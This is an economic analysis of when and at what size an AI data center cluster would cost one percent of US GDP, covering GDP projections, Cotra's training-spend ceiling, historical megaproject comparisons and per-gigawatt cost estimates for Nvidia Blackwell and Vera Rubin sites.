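# The first AI cluster costing one percent of US GDP: its size and timing

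## What the one percent threshold is and where it comes from

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters, which are many thousands of specialised chips at one site, networked so they can work on one job. The largest site running in December 2026 has about one gigawatt of computing power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its equipment cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers have announced sites several times larger, and the biggest signed plan, PORTS-Pike in Ohio, is for about eight gigawatts by 2032.

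One percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) is now about $331 billion, more than any single cluster has cost. Since 2020, AI forecasters have used one percent of GDP as a ceiling on what anyone would pay for one training run, the computation that produces a model and often takes months.

### The sum in dollars

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines GDP as what all the goods and services produced within the United States are worth at market prices, whoever owns the businesses that make them. Nominal GDP measures that output at current prices, without adjusting for inflation, so it is suitable for comparison with construction budgets, which are also in current dollars. Quarterly figures are annual rates, so a third-quarter GDP of $33 trillion means that a full year of output at that quarter's pace would total $33 trillion.

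The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the figures, first estimated nominal GDP for the third quarter of 2026 at $33.010 trillion, up from $32.563 trillion in the second. Both figures appear in *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a bulletin from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of the quarter's nominal growth from an annual rate of 5.6 percent to 6.2 percent. One quarter of growth at the new rate brings the second-quarter level to about $33.06 trillion, and one percent of that is $331 billion.

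The threshold is one percent of nominal GDP in whatever year a cluster might reach it, so it rises with real growth and inflation. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects real growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027, with inflation settling near 2 percent. Its debt projections, given both in dollars and as shares of GDP, imply nominal growth of about 3.9 percent a year over the decade. The private forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect real growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year through 2029 and long-run inflation a little above 2 percent, which together imply nominal growth of about 4.5 percent a year. The White House's budget assumptions (2026) are the most optimistic, with nominal growth of about 5 percent a year.

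One percent of US nominal GDP, in billions of dollars:

| Year | 4% growth | 5% growth | White House projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 331 | 331 | 325 |
| 2028 | 358 | 364 | 360 |
| 2030 | 387 | 402 | 398 |
| 2032 | 418 | 443 | 438 |

The two growth columns start from the third-quarter level. The White House column uses annual averages from a projection that the administration finalized in November 2025, so it begins a little lower.

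Assuming 5 percent annual growth instead of 4 percent raises the 2032 threshold by only $25 billion, which is probably less than a single gigawatt will cost. But recent growth has been faster than the long-run rate in any of these projections. Nominal GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 6 percent higher than a year earlier, and six more years at that pace would put the threshold near $470 billion. An AI boom could raise it further, but would presumably also raise what companies can afford.

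### Cotra's ceiling on a training run

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (the TAI of the title), meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this she needed to know how much computation the training would take. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and worked through six hypotheses about what that amount might be. These are the "biological anchors". (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.)

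She then needed to know how much computation a buyer could afford in any given year. Three trends affect how that amount compares with the requirement: better algorithms, which lower the requirement; cheaper computing; and willingness to spend. The one percent figure concerns willingness to spend.

Cotra's spending path starts at $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) for the most expensive training run of 2025. It doubles every two years, then slows until it reaches a cap of one percent of the largest national economy's GDP. After that, it can grow only as fast as that economy, whose real growth she put at 3 percent a year.

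The ceiling greatly slows the forecast growth in computation. In Cotra's central case, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. While spending also doubles every two years, the amount of computation a buyer can afford doubles about every 13 months. Once spending reaches the ceiling, nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper computing, and the doubling time rises to about 27 months.

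These inputs imply that spending would reach the one percent ceiling in the 2040s at the earliest. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 percent real growth, one percent of GDP would be a little over $400 billion in 2042, in 2020 dollars. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would pass that level in 2042 or 2043. Cotra's path slows before it reaches the ceiling, so the actual date would be somewhat later. Scott Alexander's essay on the report gives her figure for 2040 as $100 billion. Unbroken doubling would give about $180 billion by then, so either her path has already begun to slow or Alexander rounded down considerably.

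Cotra based the one percent figure on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon, as precedents for how much of its output a country has been willing to put into one urgent technical project. She chose the largest national economy over the world economy because she expected coordination to stay weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She acknowledged her uncertainty. She also suggested a more detailed approach, which would start from the firm and estimate the global surplus that a transformative model would create, how much of it the developer could keep as profit, and how large the biggest firms would be by then.

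The two-year doubling had a separate basis. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Cotra estimated how much companies would be willing to spend on a whole AI project, then applied a ratio between that total and the computing cost of the final training run. The same essay objects that this relies on many assumptions, any of which could fail. It calls $1 billion in 2025 too high, and it treats the case where companies have a clear incentive to build a transformative model as an upper bound, whereas Cotra included that case in a median estimate. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with answers from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and finds that their views on willingness to spend differed substantially from hers.

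The one percent threshold is a judgment about how large a project people would attempt, based mainly on two precedents. There is no economic or engineering limit at that level.

### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo compare

Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo reached one percent of GDP in a single year. By Alexander's figure, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.5 percent of US GDP at its peak, which would be about $165 billion a year at today's GDP. NASA's whole budget peaked in 1966 at just under $6 billion, about 0.7 percent of GDP, and roughly half of it went to Apollo. Cotra's one percent ceiling is therefore about double the Manhattan Project's peak and nearly three times Apollo's.

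Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* also uses share of GDP to size a hypothetical government project that would pool the private sector's AI chips. Epoch argued that the US could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, even with limits on electric power, if investment in computing reached a share of GDP similar to that of one of the two programs at its peak.

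Those are yearly shares, but the owner of a cluster pays for it over several years. If construction took four years, a $331 billion cluster would cost about a quarter of one percent of GDP a year, half the Manhattan Project's peak share. Total costs are a better comparison. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, a little under one percent of GDP in 1945. Apollo cost roughly $25 billion, about 2.5 percent of GDP in the year of the first Moon landing. As a share of GDP, a cluster at the threshold would therefore cost about as much as the entire Manhattan Project and less than half as much as Apollo.

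The precedents may also understate how much companies would spend on AI. Human-level AI would be very profitable, as Alexander points out, and companies might pay a great deal for it, whereas the atomic bomb and the Moon landing did not have to earn their money back. But the need to earn money back could also limit spending. A company's lenders will want to see revenue, while a government can fund a project that loses money for as long as voters and legislators put up with it.

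### The run and the machine

Cotra's ceiling applies to the cost of one training run, but a cluster is used for many runs over several years, as well as for smaller experiments and answering users. A run that occupies the whole cluster for three or four months uses only a small part of its working life, so it costs a small part of the cluster's price. A cluster could therefore cost one percent of GDP long before any training run did. For a single run to cost that much, the developer would need a far more expensive cluster, or years of time on this one.

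A *site*, or campus, is a group of data center buildings near each other that share one owner or operator. It may hold one cluster or several. For example, a site with eight gigawatts of chips split among four separate clusters does not contain an eight-gigawatt cluster.

*IT power* is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, written "IT-GW" when measured in gigawatts. *Facility power* is IT power plus cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, and is usually between 1.1 and 1.4. A phrase like "a one-gigawatt data center" is therefore ambiguous. If the gigawatt is facility power, the computing hardware gets about 0.91 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.1 and 0.71 at a PUE of 1.4.

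*Capital cost* is the cost of building and equipping a site, including suppliers' profit margins but excluding yearly bills for electricity, staff and repairs. It consists of the cost of computing hardware and the cost of everything else, called *land, power and shell*. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often count them in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Two measures of chip improvement are *price-performance*, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, and *energy efficiency*, the computing speed per watt.

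### Three ways to count a crossing

The date at which a project crosses one percent of GDP can shift by years depending on what one counts.

The loosest measure of a cluster's cost is its announced budget. That figure may cover several sites or a decade of spending, and nobody is committed to spending it until contracts are signed.

Money spent to date is stronger evidence, but it includes deposits on equipment that has not arrived, empty buildings and, over a long enough period, chips that the owner has already thrown out. An owner who replaced the hardware every five years could eventually spend one percent of GDP on a site that never held a cluster worth that much.

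The strictest count is what the owner paid for all the chips now operating together and for the buildings, cooling and power supply that serve them, without subtracting depreciation.

Suppose a company announces a $450 billion site in 2027. It spends $90 billion a year from 2027 through 2031, each year's equipment starts operating the following year, and nominal GDP grows 4.5 percent a year. The announced budget passes the threshold in 2027. Cumulative spending passes it in 2031, when it reaches $450 billion against a threshold of $412 billion. The equipment in operation passes it in 2032, when the threshold is about $430 billion, but only if everything from the first years is still running. If the company has retired $50 billion of old chips by then without replacing them, the site has $400 billion of working equipment and falls short.

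The main test in this report is the cost of equipment running at one time, because only this measure describes a machine someone can use. Announced budgets and money already spent are still useful early signs of where such a machine might appear.

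## What one gigawatt of AI data center costs

A cluster's cost depends on how many gigawatts of computing hardware it holds and what each gigawatt costs to build and equip. One gigawatt of IT power costs about $40 billion with Blackwell, the generation of chips that Nvidia mainly sold in 2025, and roughly $50 billion to $60 billion with Vera Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in August 2026.

Published estimates range from $24 billion to $60 billion. They cover different generations of chips, and some are for a gigawatt of facility power, which supports less hardware than a gigawatt of IT power. Chip costs also depend on the buyer, because Google and Amazon design some of their own chips and avoid Nvidia's profit margin on those.

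### Where the money goes

Nvidia sells its AI chips in cabinets called racks. The standard Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation) and the other processors, cables and switches that let them work as one computer.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in 2025 that a data center costs about $35 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt is enough for about 5,900 racks, and each rack adds $5.9 million to the cost, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Bernstein based the estimate on discussions with people in the industry and on outside infrastructure data, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article on the estimate.

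Bernstein also gave shares of the total for most of the parts. In dollars, they come to:

| Part | Share of cost | $ billions per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 3% | 1.1 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | 2.1 |
| Transformers | 5% | 1.8 |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% | 1.4 |
| Cooling | 4% | 1.4 |
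| Other electrical and mechanical plant | about 14% | about 5 |
| Buildings, land and the remainder | about 10% | about 3.5 |

The last two rows come from subtraction. Bernstein put all electrical and mechanical systems at close to a third of the total, and the named items account for a little over half of that. Nvidia's gross profit (its revenue minus the cost of making what it sells) is about 29 percent of the total, or $10 billion per gigawatt, which is nearly as much as all the electrical and mechanical systems cost.

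A thousand acres of land at $250,000 an acre would cost $250 million, less than one percent of Bernstein's total. A grid connection needs high-voltage substations, which typically cost tens of millions of dollars each, so a large site's substations probably cost a few hundred million dollars in total. A long new transmission line could cost much more.

On-site power generation adds more than either. A site with one gigawatt of IT power might need 1.3 gigawatts at peak. At $2,500 per kilowatt, which is in line with recent prices for large US gas plants, a plant that size would cost a little over $3 billion, or perhaps $4 billion with spare turbines. That would raise the cost of the site by less than 10 percent. Bernstein's $2.1 billion for generators and turbines would cover backup generators or a modest power plant, but probably not both.

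Other estimates of the non-hardware costs are similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts them at $14 billion per gigawatt, including electrical and mechanical equipment, buildings, construction labor and land. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a US construction cost of $8 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The estimates differ much more on hardware.

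### Blackwell and Vera Rubin prices

Epoch's figures come from a database of individual sites. Its researchers infer how much power each site can handle from the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, then check the result against permits and company statements. They also model which chips each site contains. They estimate that a site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware.

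ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reached a much lower figure for a hypothetical US site with 400 megawatts of facility power. At $10 million per megawatt, construction costs $4 billion. The site has room for 2,154 Blackwell racks at $2.6 million each, which adds $5.6 billion. The total is $9.6 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt.

ChinaTalk's estimate is far below Bernstein's partly because it leaves out networking beyond the rack. It also leaves out the price of ordinary servers and storage, though it sets aside power for them. The rack prices themselves are similar. Bernstein's $3.4 million of computing hardware per rack includes nearly $800,000 of networking, and without that it is about $2.6 million, like ChinaTalk's. Adding Bernstein's networking costs brings ChinaTalk's estimate to about $28 billion per gigawatt, and most of the remaining difference comes from ChinaTalk's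 lower construction costs.

Nvidia's own figures have generally been higher. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in August 2025, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that a gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's part. (Nvidia's fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025.) Bernstein suggested that Huang was looking ahead to later chips, which would cost more per gigawatt.

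That was probably right. A year later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper (the generation before Blackwell), $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Huang's $35 billion is well above the Blackwell figure, and in his 2025 answer he next described the chips in a Rubin system.

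Kress's figures are what Nvidia could earn from a customer who bought everything from it, including CPUs, networking and specialised Groq chips for running finished models. A customer who bought another company's switches would pay Nvidia less. Nvidia's customers are often short of power and want as much computing as possible from what they have, so Nvidia is not trying to lower the cost of a gigawatt. *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Huang told analysts on the same call that fitting a trillion dollars' worth of computing into one gigawatt would be a wonderful outcome.

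Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's racks, estimated in June 2026 that a one-gigawatt site using Vera Rubin would cost up to $47 billion and hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Its chairman, Young Liu, gave these figures (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The racks would cost $32.4 billion in total, leaving $14.6 billion for everything else, which is close to Epoch's $14 billion.

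The rack price is uncertain. Mujtaba also cites a Morgan Stanley component breakdown that puts a Vera Rubin rack at about $8 million, which would lower Foxconn's total to about $43 billion. At either price, a Vera Rubin rack costs about three times as much as a Blackwell rack. It also uses more power, so fewer racks fit in a gigawatt and the cost per gigawatt rises less than the price per rack.

In Berlin in October 2026, Huang put the cost at about $50 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026), the figure covers the site, electricity supply, construction, computing and storage equipment, and cooling. If Nvidia earned the full $40 billion from such a site, only $10 billion would be left for everything else, less than Epoch, Bernstein or Foxconn allowed. Huang may have been rounding down, or thinking of a customer who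 buys less than Nvidia's full product range.

These Vera Rubin prices are probably the most useful for sites now under construction. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies got the new racks working in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took.

Prices are still rising. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that memory chips had become far more expensive than it expected, and that it would raise its own prices in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. It expected the increases to cover only part of the extra cost, so its gross margin would fall from 75 percent to 72 or 73 percent. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also reports a revised pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin ordered in 2027 will therefore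 probably cost more than one ordered in 2026.

Company filings do not settle the cost per gigawatt, because companies usually report capital spending for a whole business and not for each site. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, a page for investors, takes two figures from SpaceX's filing for the second quarter of 2026, $15.8 billion of capital spending on AI that quarter and 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Dividing the spending by the capacity gives about $11 billion per gigawatt. This is not a construction cost, because SpaceX built the capacity over a much longer period and presumably spent some of the quarter's money on equipment that was not yet running.

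### IT power or facility power

Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so a site that can draw one gigawatt has about 0.77 gigawatts for computing. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is therefore lower, typically about $30 billion, compared with $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Those two costs differ by a factor of nearly 1.5, though, rather than 1.3. Rounding may explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that Epoch AI's $44 billion figure is per gigawatt of server power. In a separate analysis of data center electricity use, Epoch counts the switches between servers as IT equipment but not as part of the servers. If the $44 billion figure also excludes the power those switches use, the cost per gigawatt of all IT power would be about $39 billion.

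Overhead can be even greater. Nvidia says up to 40 percent of the power at a gigawatt site can be lost before it reaches the computing hardware, through inefficient cooling and capacity that operators hold in reserve. Nvidia is promoting a design meant to reduce those losses, so 40 percent is probably near the worst case.

Bernstein, Foxconn and Huang do not specify whether their published figures are per gigawatt of facility power or of IT power. Bernstein's rack count for one gigawatt implies 169 kilowatts per Blackwell rack, while ChinaTalk assumes that a rack draws 145. If the other 24 kilowatts go to cooling, Bernstein was counting facility power, and its $35 billion estimate comes to about $41 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If they go to switches, storage and ordinary servers, Bernstein was counting IT power, and the estimate stays at $35 billion.

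Foxconn's 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt would hold about 256,000 GPUs. Kress said in August that 4.25 gigawatts at the PORTS-Pike site would hold about 1.5 million, or 353,000 per gigawatt. The second count is about 1.4 times the first, which is at the top of the usual range for the ratio of facility power to IT power. So Foxconn may have been counting facility power and Nvidia IT power, which would also help explain why Foxconn's racks cost $32 billion per gigawatt while Nvidia expects up to $40 billion of revenue. But this evidence is only suggestive, because Kress gave the PORTS-Pike count as a rough figure for each generation of systems installed there and didn't tie it to Vera Rubin.

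### Chips at the builder's own cost

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs at very large sites. Google and Amazon still pay manufacturers, and usually a design partner such as Broadcom, but these suppliers charge smaller margins than Nvidia.

Bernstein's figures allow a rough estimate of the saving. A chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 at a 70 percent gross margin, and for $60 at the 50 percent margin Bernstein assumed for custom chips. GPUs make up 39 percent of a site's cost, so a 40 percent cut in their price lowers the total by about 16 percent, from $35 billion to a little under $30 billion. The original $35 billion would then buy about 19 percent more racks. Investing.com's article gives 19 percent for both the extra racks and the saving, but by this arithmetic the saving is about 16 percent.

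Comments from Broadcom and AMD, another AI chip supplier, suggest a similar figure. In 2025, both companies described a revenue opportunity of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Adding Epoch's $14 billion for everything else gives $29 billion to $34 billion, although a customer might also need to buy some hardware from other suppliers.

The gap could be much wider with Vera Rubin. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October. If Vera Rubin's margin is about the same, $40 billion of Nvidia equipment costs about $10 billion to make. A supplier with a 50 percent margin could sell it for $20 billion. No supplier offers that equipment at that price, and a company that designs its own chips must also pay its engineers. Still, half or more of the price of a Vera Rubin gigawatt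 may be Nvidia's gross profit.

A company with its own chips therefore needs more gigawatts to spend one percent of GDP. Whether it gets more computing for its money depends on how fast those chips are.

### The estimates on one basis

The next table converts the main estimates to cost per gigawatt of IT power, in billions of dollars. Where it is unclear whether an estimate refers to IT power or facility power, the table gives both possibilities, taking facility power as 1.2 times IT power. ChinaTalk specified facility power and an overhead factor of 1.11, so its row uses that factor. Nvidia's August 2026 figure covers only the company's own products, so the table adds Epoch's $14 billion for everything else.

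| Estimate | Chips | Published total | Hardware | Everything else | Cost per IT-GW, if published per IT-GW | Cost per IT-GW, if published per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Blackwell | 24 | 14 | 10 | – | 27 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | Blackwell | 35 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 42 |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical of tracked sites | 44 | 30 | 14 | 39–44 | – |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | Probably Rubin | 50–60 | 35 | 15–25 | 50–60 | 60–72 |
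| Foxconn, June 2026, in Mujtaba | Vera Rubin | 47 | 32 | 15 | 47 | 56 |
| Nvidia, August 2026, plus Epoch's other costs | Vera Rubin | 54 | 40 | 14 | 54 | 62 |
| Huang, October 2026, in EconoTimes | Vera Rubin | 50 | – | – | 50 | 60 |

Estimates for Blackwell-era sites range from $35 billion to $44 billion per IT-GW, excluding ChinaTalk's incomplete hardware bill. The 2026 estimates for Vera Rubin range from $47 billion to $62 billion, with $55 billion a reasonable middle value. These estimates are not fully independent, because Nvidia and Foxconn both sell the equipment and outside analysts often rely on the same few reports of rack prices.

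No row gives a separate cost for a power plant large enough to run the whole site. Huang's October figure includes electricity supply, which could mean anything from a substation to a gas plant. Announced budgets are even harder to compare. The $500 billion reported for PORTS-Pike, for example, could include power plants or several generations of chips, so dividing it by the site's gigawatts may not give the cost of the equipment running at any one time.

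### The cost per year

A site's owner also needs to know the annual cost of a gigawatt, which the site's revenue has to cover. In 2026, Epoch AI published a cost model of a typical site that a large US cloud company might own and operate, with one gigawatt of IT power and GB200 NVL72 racks. It puts the total at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the site. An earlier version, for a 100-megawatt site with older H100 servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt.

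Epoch converts construction costs into a yearly cost by multiplying the price of the equipment by a capital recovery factor. The result is like a mortgage payment, an equal amount paid each year over the equipment's life that covers the purchase price and the return investors require. For a required annual return of *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

Epoch counts an annual cost of 24 cents for each dollar spent on servers and networking and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the facility, including the building and cooling plant, because the facility lasts longer. Land does not wear out, so Epoch counts only the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

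The main inputs for capital costs are:

- **Servers and networking:** the number of racks that one gigawatt supports, multiplied by public price estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis.
- **Facility:** a construction cost index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, averaged across large US markets, plus 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling.
- **Land:** the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large data centers, and an average price from October 2024.
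- **Outside connections:** substations, sized from a utility's assumptions and priced from a transmission cost guide, and fiber-optic cable.

Electricity, the most visible operating cost, comes to about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the yearly total. Epoch assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71 percent of capacity and a PUE of 1.14 for energy use over the year. Epoch uses a higher PUE of 1.3 for capacity because a site needs enough cooling for the hottest days. One gigawatt running all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, and multiplying by 1.14 and 0.71 gives about 7.1 billion.

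Bernstein and Foxconn both put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion a year, more than twice as much. Bernstein assumed a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its figure matches a full gigawatt running continuously. Even at that price, electricity costs far less than the hardware.

Epoch also includes maintenance, staff, taxes and water. It assumes no sales tax, since most states exempt data center equipment, and reduces property tax to reflect the deals that large sites have won. Staff and water add little, by ChinaTalk's figures. The 500 employees of a large site, at $120,000 each, would cost $60 million a year, and water for a 400-megawatt Microsoft site in Wisconsin would cost about $15,000.

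The yearly cost depends much more on how long the computing hardware lasts. Epoch AI finds that the cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The increase of about $4.5 billion is more than seven times the yearly electricity bill in Epoch's model.

A simplified version shows why. Assume $27 billion of hardware, a required return of 8 percent and $2 billion a year for everything else:

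| Hardware life | Recovery factor | Hardware cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.39 | $10.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 5 years | 0.25 | $6.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 7 years | 0.19 | $5.2 billion | $7.2 billion |

These totals are close to Epoch's, which suggests that Epoch's model includes about $25 billion to $28 billion of hardware per gigawatt. That is slightly below the $30 billion in Epoch's 2025 estimate and close to Nvidia's figure of $25 billion for Blackwell.

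It is unclear which hardware lifespan is realistic. Epoch relies on depreciation periods disclosed by large cloud companies and on estimates for AI hardware. ChinaTalk uses three years but adds that chips may work for much longer, and that three years may just be when replacing them becomes economical. A short lifespan would also make the one percent threshold harder to reach, because if a site takes five years to build, its owner might retire the first racks before the last ones arrive.

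Vera Rubin raises the yearly cost along with the purchase price. By Epoch's factors, $40 billion of hardware costs $9.6 billion a year and a $14 billion facility costs $1.8 billion a year. Electricity brings the total to about $12 billion. Foxconn put hardware depreciation at six times the electricity bill, or $7.8 billion a year, which gives a lower total of about $9 billion. But depreciation only spreads out the purchase price and leaves out the return that investors require.

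Customers who rent computing pay more than Epoch's estimate of the owner's cost, because rent has to cover the owner's profit and computing is currently scarce. Stock Alarm cites Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, for an all-in rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, or $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. Stock Alarm also uses this range as the cost of *building* a gigawatt, which would put that cost at about $12 billion. No other estimate is close to that, and Stock Alarm seems to have mistaken a year's rent for a purchase price.

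Huang expects a site's revenue to be much higher than any of these costs. In Berlin he gave the example of a data center that earns $40 billion a year, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. That is the operator's revenue, which happens to equal Nvidia's revenue from selling a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. At that rate, opening three months late would lose $10 billion of revenue. Huang was introducing a product meant to speed up installation, so he had a reason to choose a large number. But even at Epoch's $8.5 billion a year, a finished Blackwell site that sat idle for three months would cost its owner about $2 billion.

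## How many gigawatts, and what training runs, one percent of GDP buys

At $55 billion per gigawatt, a middle estimate for Vera Rubin, the current threshold of $331 billion buys 6 IT-GW. That is about six times the computing power of the largest site running in December 2026. The calculation is one division:

gigawatts = threshold ÷ cost per gigawatt

The table below repeats the calculation for other costs and years. It starts with a round $300 billion because that makes the arithmetic easy to check. The thresholds for 2030 and 2032 follow the White House projection.

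Gigawatts that one percent of GDP buys:

| Cost per gigawatt | Round $300 billion | Now, $331 billion | 2030, $398 billion | 2032, $438 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion (Bernstein, Blackwell) | 8.6 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| $44 billion (Epoch AI, typical site in 2025) | 6.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| $47 billion (Foxconn, Vera Rubin) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| $55 billion (middle value, Vera Rubin) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
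| $62 billion (highest value, Vera Rubin) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| $30 billion per gigawatt of *facility* power (Epoch AI) | 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |

Every row except the last is in IT-GW, but Bernstein and Foxconn may have been counting facility power. If they were, the current threshold would buy about 7.3 IT-GW at Bernstein's cost and 5.4 at Foxconn's, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3 between facility and IT power. The 11 gigawatts of facility power in the last row would support between 7.5 and 8.5 IT-GW. Dividing the threshold by Epoch's cost per gigawatt of server power gives the lower figure, and applying the 1.3 ratio gives the higher one.

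For a cluster of Nvidia's current chips, then, one percent of GDP buys between 5 and 7 IT-GW today.

### What moves the result most

The cost per gigawatt has the largest effect. The current answer is 9.5 IT-GW using the cheapest row and 5.3 using the most expensive. Much of that difference comes from the change of chip generation, and a company ordering now will mostly pay Vera Rubin prices. But the answer still varies by a third among the Vera Rubin estimates.

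Most of the cost is hardware, so hardware prices matter more than construction prices. At Nvidia's $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt plus Epoch's $14 billion for everything else, the current threshold buys 6.1 IT-GW. A 10 percent fall in the cost of equipment would raise that to 6.6 IT-GW, while the same percentage fall in the cost of everything else would raise it only to 6.3.

The choice of supplier can matter even more. The revenue figures that Broadcom and AMD gave in 2025 imply a total cost of $29 billion to $34 billion per gigawatt, so one percent of GDP would buy roughly 10 to 11 IT-GW. A company that designs its own chips could therefore run a 9 IT-GW cluster that cost less than one percent of GDP, while a company buying Vera Rubin would have crossed that threshold some 3 IT-GW earlier. The revenue figures are more than a year old, so current custom chips may cost more.

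Confusing facility power with IT power can produce an error almost as large. If a developer's "six gigawatts" refers to facility power, the site has between 4.3 and 5.5 gigawatts for computing. At $55 billion per IT-GW, it would cost $236 billion to $300 billion, well short of the threshold in most cases.

GDP affects the number of gigawatts much less. BEA's upward revision in November raised the threshold by about half a billion dollars, enough to buy roughly eight megawatts of computing. Growth forecasts matter a little more. If GDP grows 4 percent a year, close to the 3.9 percent that CBO (2026) projects for 2028, the 2032 threshold would buy 7.6 IT-GW at $55 billion each, compared with 8.0 under the White House projection.

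The columns for 2030 and 2032 hold the cost per gigawatt at today's level, which is probably unrealistic. Under that assumption, six years of GDP growth on the White House path raise the capacity that one percent of GDP buys from 6 IT-GW to 8. If the cost per gigawatt instead rose by a little under 5 percent a year, to about $73 billion in 2032, one percent of GDP would still buy 6 IT-GW. An increase of that size over six years would not be surprising, since the cost of a whole site rose by a similar proportion between Blackwell and Vera Rubin, from about $40 billion per gigawatt to about $55 billion.

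A cluster of 8 IT-GW would cost one percent of GDP today at $41 billion per gigawatt. In 2032 it would have to cost about $55 billion per gigawatt to reach one percent, which is in the middle of the Vera Rubin estimates. Whether an eight-gigawatt plan such as PORTS-Pike would reach one percent therefore depends heavily on which cost estimate is right and on whether its eight gigawatts are IT power.

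### Adding the power plants

None of the costs in the table clearly includes a power plant large enough to run the whole site. Epoch AI assumes in its model of yearly costs that all the electricity comes from the grid, and notes that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive.

With overhead of 30 percent, a cluster of 6 IT-GW could need 7.8 gigawatts at peak, the output of about eight large nuclear reactors.

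Gas is cheaper. At $2,500 per kilowatt, 7.8 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $20 billion, or perhaps $24 billion with spare turbines. Including the higher figure raises the cost of an IT-GW from $55 billion to $59 billion, so the threshold buys 5.6 IT-GW instead of 6.0.

New nuclear plants would change the number of gigawatts much more. The two reactors completed at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost roughly $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. At that price, each IT-GW would need about $20 billion of generating capacity, and one percent of GDP would buy only 4.4 IT-GW. Later reactors might be cheaper, but a developer in a hurry would be unlikely to wait for them.

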